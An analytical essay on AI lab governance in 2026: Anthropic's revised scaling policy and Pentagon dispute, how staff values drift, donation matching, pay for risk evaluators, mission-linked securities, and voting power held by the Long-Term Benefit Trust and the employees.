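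In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. The company promised to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with those capabilities. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a more flexible one. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company to publishing safety plans and regular risk reports. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop alone if competitors kept going.

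The change is hard to attribute to one motive. Anthropic had raised $30 billion less than two weeks earlier, and a binding promise to stop training could have worried investors. But the argument about competitors also follows from the founders' belief that the world is safer with a careful lab near the front. They had hoped that other labs and governments would adopt similar rules, which had only partly happened by 2026. Competition and disappointment about regulation therefore explain the change at least as well as money does. There was no wave of public resignations over it. Zarkesh and Coxon left months later, and they objected to the race as a whole.

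Anthropic's older promise to pause predicted its conduct poorly. The company dropped the promise, then delayed its next big training run that autumn anyway.

### The Pentagon's terms

The same week it changed its safety policy, Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's demand to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Amodei insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon threatened to end a contract worth up to $200 million and to label the company a supply-chain risk, which could drive away other customers that worked with the military. Amodei still refused on February 26, and the government carried out both threats.

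The $200 million contract was worth only roughly five days' revenue to Anthropic, which was bringing in about $14 billion a year. The label was a much bigger risk. In March Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic was suing over the label, so it had reason to emphasise the damage, but the threat was plausible.

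The refusal probably did not cost Anthropic any revenue. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store within days, and by early April annualised revenue had passed $30 billion. Most of that growth probably came from businesses that wanted a good programming tool and would have bought it anyway. Revenue might have grown faster without the dispute, but nobody can know. The refusal may also have helped with recruitment.

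The refusal's value as evidence of motive depends on what Amodei expected in February. Accepting the Pentagon's terms was surely the safer commercial choice, although an executive driven by money could have gambled that customers and staff would reward a refusal. The refusal is therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic's leaders would risk a large sum for a specific moral limit. It is weaker evidence about employees, though Anthropic's researchers had made a deal harder to reach, and some might have quit if the company had accepted one. Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of robotics, resigned in protest after OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

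Anthropic gave up one commitment and kept another in the same week because pausing alone would have let competitors take the lead, whereas refusing two military uses did not slow its research. People who believe that a careful lab must stay near the front can much more easily keep promises that don't slow research, even when those promises are expensive. An outsider predicting which promises a lab will keep should therefore ask whether keeping them would make it fall behind competitors, as well as how much money they would cost.

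### Hospitals and microfinance

Hospitals provide a larger sample of organisations that switched from a charitable structure to a commercial one. Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha (2014) compared 237 American hospitals that converted to for-profit status between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar hospitals that did not. Profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converted hospitals and by 0.4 at the others. Changes in death rates and in the share of patients who were poor or from ethnic minorities did not differ significantly between the two groups.

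In an earlier, less reassuring study, Gabriel Picone, Shin-Yi Chou and Frank Sloan (2002) found that profits rose markedly, staffing fell and more patients died in the first one to two years after a hospital converted to for-profit status. The decline in quality was much smaller after that. They did not see a similar decline when for-profit hospitals became public or nonprofit. The two studies covered different periods and used different comparisons, so the later one does not disprove the earlier one.

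Together, these findings are a reason not to infer harm from a change in legal form, or safety from the lack of an immediate scandal. Picone and his colleagues note that mortality is hard for outsiders to monitor, because sicker patients die more often at any hospital. The safety of an unreleased AI model is even harder to monitor, and there are not hundreds of similar labs to compare.

Many microfinance lenders, which make small loans to poor people, began as charities, including Compartamos in Mexico. When Compartamos listed its shares in 2007, its owners sold about 30% of the company for roughly $450 million. It was charging interest of more than 80% a year at the time, and critics said it had betrayed its mission. Yet when Manuela Angelucci, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman later randomised which areas in part of northern Mexico received its loans, they found little sign of harm and modest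 benefits on average, though the loans didn't transform people's lives.

Compartamos may not be typical. Roy Mersland and Øystein Strøm (2010) studied lenders from many countries over 11 years, using average loan size as one sign of whether they were abandoning poorer customers. Average loan size had not grown across the industry, but higher profits tended to go with larger loans. Similarly, an AI lab can become much more commercial without abandoning its stated purpose, but it may still face pressure to abandon it.

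### How a lab can drift when hardly anyone changes their mind

A lab's workforce can change its priorities through hiring alone. Suppose that 80% of a lab's 100 staff put the mission first, but only 30% of newcomers do. Nobody leaves, and nobody's values change. If the lab grows by a fraction *g* in a year, the mission-first share goes from *s* to

> (s + 0.3g) ÷ (1 + g)

| Time | Staff if the lab doubles every year | Share who put the mission first |
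|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 80% |
| After one year | 200 | 55% |
| After two years | 400 | 42.5% |
| After three years | 800 | about 36% |

Staff could support a proposal to give up revenue for safety by four to one at the start, then reject it two years later after rapid hiring. If a lab grew by 152% a year, the rate Zeki found among Anthropic's researchers and engineers, the share of staff who put the mission first would fall just below half within one year. Real labs have grown at comparable rates. OpenAI grew from about 100 staff in March 2019 to about 4,500 in 2026, so even if everyone from March 2019 had stayed, they would make up about 2% of the workforce.

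Departures of committed staff speed this up, as when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, while newcomers who adopt their colleagues' values slow it down.

Turnover explains how staff react to a decision better than it explains the decision itself. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit and were in charge when it created the capped-profit company. All seven of Anthropic's founders were still there when it gave up its promise to pause. Hassabis was at DeepMind throughout. Since the same people made the promises and changed them, pressure from competitors explains the changes better than turnover does.

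Suppose three labs each want to test every new model for six months, but none will test for more than two months longer than its fastest rival. All three test for six months. Then a fourth lab enters the market and tests for one month, so the others cut their testing to three. Their managers care about safety as much as before, and would return to six months if the fourth lab tested for six.

Competition seems to have repeatedly influenced AI labs' decisions. In January 2018 Musk warned that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied that they must not destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race", and in the same email proposed growing from about 100 people to 900 in two years. In April 2023, after ChatGPT's success, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group to move faster. Anthropic cited its competitors' progress as a reason for releasing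 Claude, and later for changing its safety policy.

The founders helped create this pressure. OpenAI began as an alternative to DeepMind, and Anthropic as an alternative to OpenAI, so each attempt to build a more careful lab added another competitor. Hiring more committed staff would not restore the six months of testing in the example as long as their managers felt they had to keep up with the fourth lab. A rule requiring all four labs to test for six months would restore it without changing anyone's values.

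## Giving equity away and designing pay to protect a mission

A lab can't end competitive pressure on its own, but it can decide how to pay its staff. It can help them give their shares away, so that they have less to gain personally from commercial success. It can also pay some of them in ways that don't reward a higher share price.

### Anthropic's donation match

Anthropic matches the shares its employees give to charity. For staff who joined by 2024, it adds three shares for every one they give, on up to half of their stock. For later hires, it adds one for one, on up to a quarter. Canelakes reports that about half of the staff take part, and TechCrunch estimates that they have pledged about $23 billion of stock.

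Suppose Leila, who joined in 2023, owns a share worth $80 that cost her almost nothing. If she sold it, she would pay about $30 in tax, close to the top combined rate for a Californian, and keep $50. Giving the share away therefore costs her $50.

| What the owner does with an $80 share | Cost to the owner | Charity receives | Charity receives per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives it, with a 3-to-1 match | $50 | $320 | $6.40 |
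| Gives it, with a 1-to-1 match | $50 | $160 | $3.20 |
| Gives it, with no match | $50 | $80 | $1.60 |
| Sells it and gives the cash | $50 | $50 | $1.00 |

If Leila can also deduct the full $80 from her taxable income, she would save up to $28 in federal tax, which could bring her cost down to about $22.

Other shareholders bear the cost of the match. The Information's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* makes this point about the resulting accounting expense. TechCrunch values the matching stock at roughly $53 billion, based on $95 a share. That is about 3% of the company, and $2.30 for every dollar pledged. Anthropic matches some gifts at three to one and the rest at one to one, so about 65% of the pledged stock must have received the higher match, which means it came from people who joined by 2024. They own much more stock than later hires, so this doesn't show that they are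 more generous.

Pledging is better evidence of motive than a good answer in a culture interview, because someone who cares only about money would not give up even $50, however much a charity received. But a person with $10 million can take part by pledging very little, and the $23 billion pledged is only about a tenth of the $232 billion reported for all staff equity, though the company would have matched at least a quarter. The half of staff who haven't pledged may not be selfish, since many joined too recently to have vested shares.

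Generosity is also different from a commitment to safety. Donors at Anthropic support causes from global health to animal welfare, and someone who gives half her fortune to fight malaria may see nothing wrong with a rushed product launch.

The match could also affect who applies for jobs. An applicant who plans to give away half of her shares gets more from a grant at Anthropic than from an equal grant elsewhere, while one who plans to keep everything gains nothing from the match. Paul, from the earlier model of motivated workers, could imitate Ines in an interview, but he could benefit from the match only by giving away shares.

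OpenAI's staff have had fewer chances to give. They need the company's permission to transfer their shares, and The Verge reported in late 2025 that OpenAI was letting current and former employees donate equity after years of delay. OpenAI has not announced a match like Anthropic's. An OpenAI donor is therefore in the third row of the table at best, and in the fourth when the company isn't allowing donations. Google DeepMind's staff can give vested Alphabet stock whenever they like, but Google matches only about $10,000 of an employee's gifts a year. Smaller donations at either company would not show that its staff were less generous, because donors there achieve much less for the same sacrifice.

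### Shares given and shares promised

Many donors use a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. Donors can't take back shares they put in, but the money may stay in the fund for years because the law sets no minimum yearly payout. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so they may still own much of the $23 billion.

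The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity is less certain. Anthropic describes the pledges in its prospectus as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't decided when they will give or to whom. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) puts their combined holdings at about 1.69 billion shares. At the listing price, 80% of that is worth $112 billion, and giving it away would reduce the average founder's holdings from about $20 billion to $4 billion.

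If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, each founder would lose ln(20 ÷ 4), or 1.61 units, the same as the earlier engineer who had $500,000 in savings and gave up $2 million. But the assumption probably fails for fortunes this large, since hardly anything a person might want to buy costs more than $4 billion.

The founders could keep the pledge without losing control of the company. Each founder has a say in their joint vote as long as they hold at least 2% of the ordinary shares they had at the listing, so they could give away 98%. For people this rich, power may be a stronger motive than money, and the pledge doesn't require them to give up power.

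Employees' gifts of equity don't transfer much voting power either. Anthropic pays the match in non-voting shares, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that two charities that own Anthropic stock have also signed irrevocable proxies letting Dario Amodei vote their shares.

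Past pledges by the very rich are a reason for caution. The historian Benjamin Soskis told AsiaOne that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, early investors in Anthropic, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally, which is much stronger evidence than a promise. The Giving Pledge that Sam Altman signed in 2024 is also not legally binding, so it deserves the same caution as the promises of Anthropic's founders.

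### Why donors still want the share price to rise

A donor who gives away shares has less reason to want personal wealth, but she may care more about the share price than she did before. Suppose that Leila has $4 million of shares and values a dollar for her chosen charities at α dollars of her own. She pledges half of the shares, and Anthropic adds three for each one. Ignoring tax, the value she attaches to the stock, in millions of dollars, changes from 4 to

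> 2 + 8α

If α is 0.5, the value rises to 6. A 10% fall in the share price would then bother her as much as losing $600,000 of her own money, compared with $400,000 before the pledge.

The choice of 0.5 hardly matters. Pledging $2 million is worthwhile to Leila only if 8α is greater than 2, which means 2 + 8α is greater than 4. So everyone who pledges because the gift seems worth its cost ends up with a larger financial and moral stake in the share price. This need not hold for someone who gives out of duty or to be free of a conflict of interest.

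Charitable money also gives staff a respectable argument for commercial success. TechCrunch estimates Anthropic's charitable commitments at $156 billion, counting employees' pledges, the match and the 5% of its stock that the company gave to the Public Benefit Fund. A 10% rise in the share price would add $15.6 billion. If charities could save a life for every $5,000, that would save about 3.1 million people, or 0.04% of the world's population. An altruist who counted only lives might accept a decision that raised the share price by 10% even if it increased the risk of extinction by less than 0.04 percentage points.

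Charities could not spend that much money so effectively, and the calculation leaves out future generations. But nobody can measure a 0.04-point change in the risk of extinction, so a donor who wanted to approve a launch could easily persuade herself that the added risk was smaller. The Public Benefit Fund adds to the temptation, because Anthropic's board may give it another 2% of the company each time its value rises by half.

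Selling the donated shares would remove most of this pull. If the charity sold them as soon as the lock-up ended and bought a broad mix of investments, the good the donor hoped to do would no longer depend on Anthropic's success. She would still have a financial interest in the shares she kept.

### Cash and recusal for people who judge risk

Some people in AI safety want labs to pay only cash to risk evaluators, who test whether a model is safe to release. An evaluator without shares gains nothing directly when a dangerous model passes its tests. Altman's 2015 idea of paying OpenAI's researchers in Y Combinator stock had a similar purpose.

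Replacing equity with cash costs much less if a company does it only for evaluators, which weakens the usual objection that young companies can't afford it. If a mid-level researcher earns $850,000 a year, two thirds of it in equity, replacing the equity would cost about $570 million a year for 1,000 researchers, but only $28 million for 50 evaluators on the same pay. Anthropic took in $28 million about every four hours in the third quarter of 2026.

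Recruitment is a harder problem. An evaluator who had taken cash instead of $570,000 of Anthropic shares in February 2026 would have missed a fourfold rise in their value by November. The most capable people might avoid the job, and anyone who moved into it from another team would still own their old shares.

The main weakness of paying evaluators in cash is that they usually only advise the executives who make the decisions. A chief executive with billions of dollars of stock can overrule an evaluator who has none. The evaluator also depends on that executive's goodwill for promotion, so even her advice may not be fully independent.

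A recusal rule keeps anyone with a large stake in a decision from taking part in it. An American federal judge must step aside if she owns even one share in a company that is a party to the case. Another judge can take over because courts have many judges with no stake in the company.

A lab has no such supply, because nearly everyone who understands its newest model well enough to judge it also owns shares. Strict recusal would leave the decision to people who know much less and would have to rely on reports written by shareholders. Recusal would work better if the lab also had evaluators who were paid in cash and could report directly to those making the decision.

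### Shares and debt that depend on the mission

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* discusses performance share units, which give staff more or fewer shares after about three years depending on whether the company meets a target. Some companies already use them to reward executives for cutting carbon emissions. An AI lab could give staff more shares if it met its safety goals and fewer if it had an accident.

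The proposal's main weakness is that whoever measured safety would control much of other people's pay. A board that had drifted from the mission could set easy targets, so the chapter suggests an outside referee like the trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors. Even an honest referee would depend on staff to report problems. If a serious incident cost every employee part of their pay, an engineer who found one would face pressure from colleagues to keep quiet.

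The penalty may also be too small. Suppose that a rushed launch would raise a lab's value by 10% and the chance of a serious accident by five percentage points. Daniel, who has $5 million of shares, stands to gain $500,000. If he would lose all his shares after an accident, the added risk costs him only about

> 5% × $5.5 million = $275,000

in expectation. He would still profit from the launch, though all of his equity depended on safety.

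The chapter also warns that a three-year target can't restrain people whose work may cause harm decades later. This objection is weaker than it was in 2025, at least for staff such as Evan Hubinger who see a serious risk of catastrophe within ten years. But the worst outcome would leave nobody to enforce the penalty, so safety-linked shares can only discourage smaller accidents that come first.

Other proposals use debt to penalize the whole company for abandoning its mission. A lab that issues a corporate social responsibility bond does not have to repay it if it meets its social goals. "Flexible low yield paper" is a low-interest loan that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which shrinks existing owners' stakes. Either would let a lab raise cash to pay staff, and would give those who own shares a reason to resist mission drift.

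Both depend on lenders who will accept a poor return for the sake of the mission, and the chapter describes the shortage of such lenders as the main obstacle. Daniel's lab is worth $1 trillion. If abandoning its mission would raise its value by 10%, the lab would need about $100 billion of these bonds to cancel the gain. That is about a sixth of the $617 billion that Americans gave to all charities in 2025, by TechCrunch's count. If the lab had only $1 billion of bonds, abandoning the mission would cost Daniel $5,000 and gain him $500,000.

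Unlike a private start-up, a listed company such as Anthropic could at least offer these bonds to the public. The bonds might also improve enforcement. Shareholders may be able to sue the trustees who oversee Anthropic's mission, but according to the chapter, they probably wouldn't sue over a strategy that was unsafe but profitable. Bondholders would have a financial reason to look for broken promises, because they would get their money back only if the lab had broken its promises.

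All these arrangements are easier to adopt if competitors adopt them too. Otherwise, an engineer who thinks the warnings about AI are exaggerated can move to a lab whose shares come with no safety conditions.

### What Anthropic's employees can vote on

Since its listing, Anthropic has had five classes of shares, three of which separate voting rights from the right to profits.

| Class | Main holders | Share of profits? | Votes |
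|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, staff and founders | Yes | Together, 49.9% of general stockholder votes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and the Public Benefit Fund | Yes | None, unless the law requires it |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | No | 50.1% of general stockholder votes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects four of the seven directors |
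| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters |

The general vote decides the other three board seats (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), so the founders can fill them without anyone else's support. If most of the founders can't agree, their share of the vote is divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. They lose that share once fewer than three of them have remained in the founders' company for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

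The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic went public. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors. Anthropic designed the trust to keep them free of any financial interest in the company, an unusually strong form of recusal. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trustees can't set strategy or run the company day to day. They influence decisions such as whether to release a model mainly through the directors they choose. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

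Class E shares give employees a narrower voting power. Anthropic limits it in the prospectus to "certain limited matters", which Popular AI describes as votes on "specified protections". Employees can't use these shares to elect directors or decide when to release a model. Employees who join a competitor lose the shares, but the shares have no cash value, so losing them doesn't add to the financial cost of leaving.

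The votes could matter most in a dispute with the trust. Before the listing, a supermajority of investors held what Fortune (2026) called a "kill switch" over Anthropic's governance. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found no provision in the company's charter that autumn for shareholders to override the trust, and inferred that any such power must come from the trust's own agreement, which was not then public. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can now overrule the trust together, employees could help the founders remove a safeguard, or could protect it by refusing to support them.

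Nobody can collect employees' votes on the stock market, because the public can buy only Class A shares. This gives employee votes one clear advantage over an investors' kill switch, which an outside investor who wanted faster profits could try to use by buying enough stock to overrule the trustees.

Employees' votes are harder to predict. Class E shares pay nothing, but most holders also own ordinary shares or options, so they could miss a large gain if the trust's directors blocked a profitable launch. As with Daniel's vote on a safety policy, though, one employee's vote would be so unlikely to decide the outcome that supporting the trust would cost her very little in expectation.

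Pressure from colleagues could have a larger effect, as it may have when OpenAI's staff signed their 2023 letter. Anthropic's founders are probably at least as popular with their staff as Altman was with his, so the founders might win an open vote whatever employees privately thought. Under a secret ballot, nobody could punish an employee for supporting the trust.
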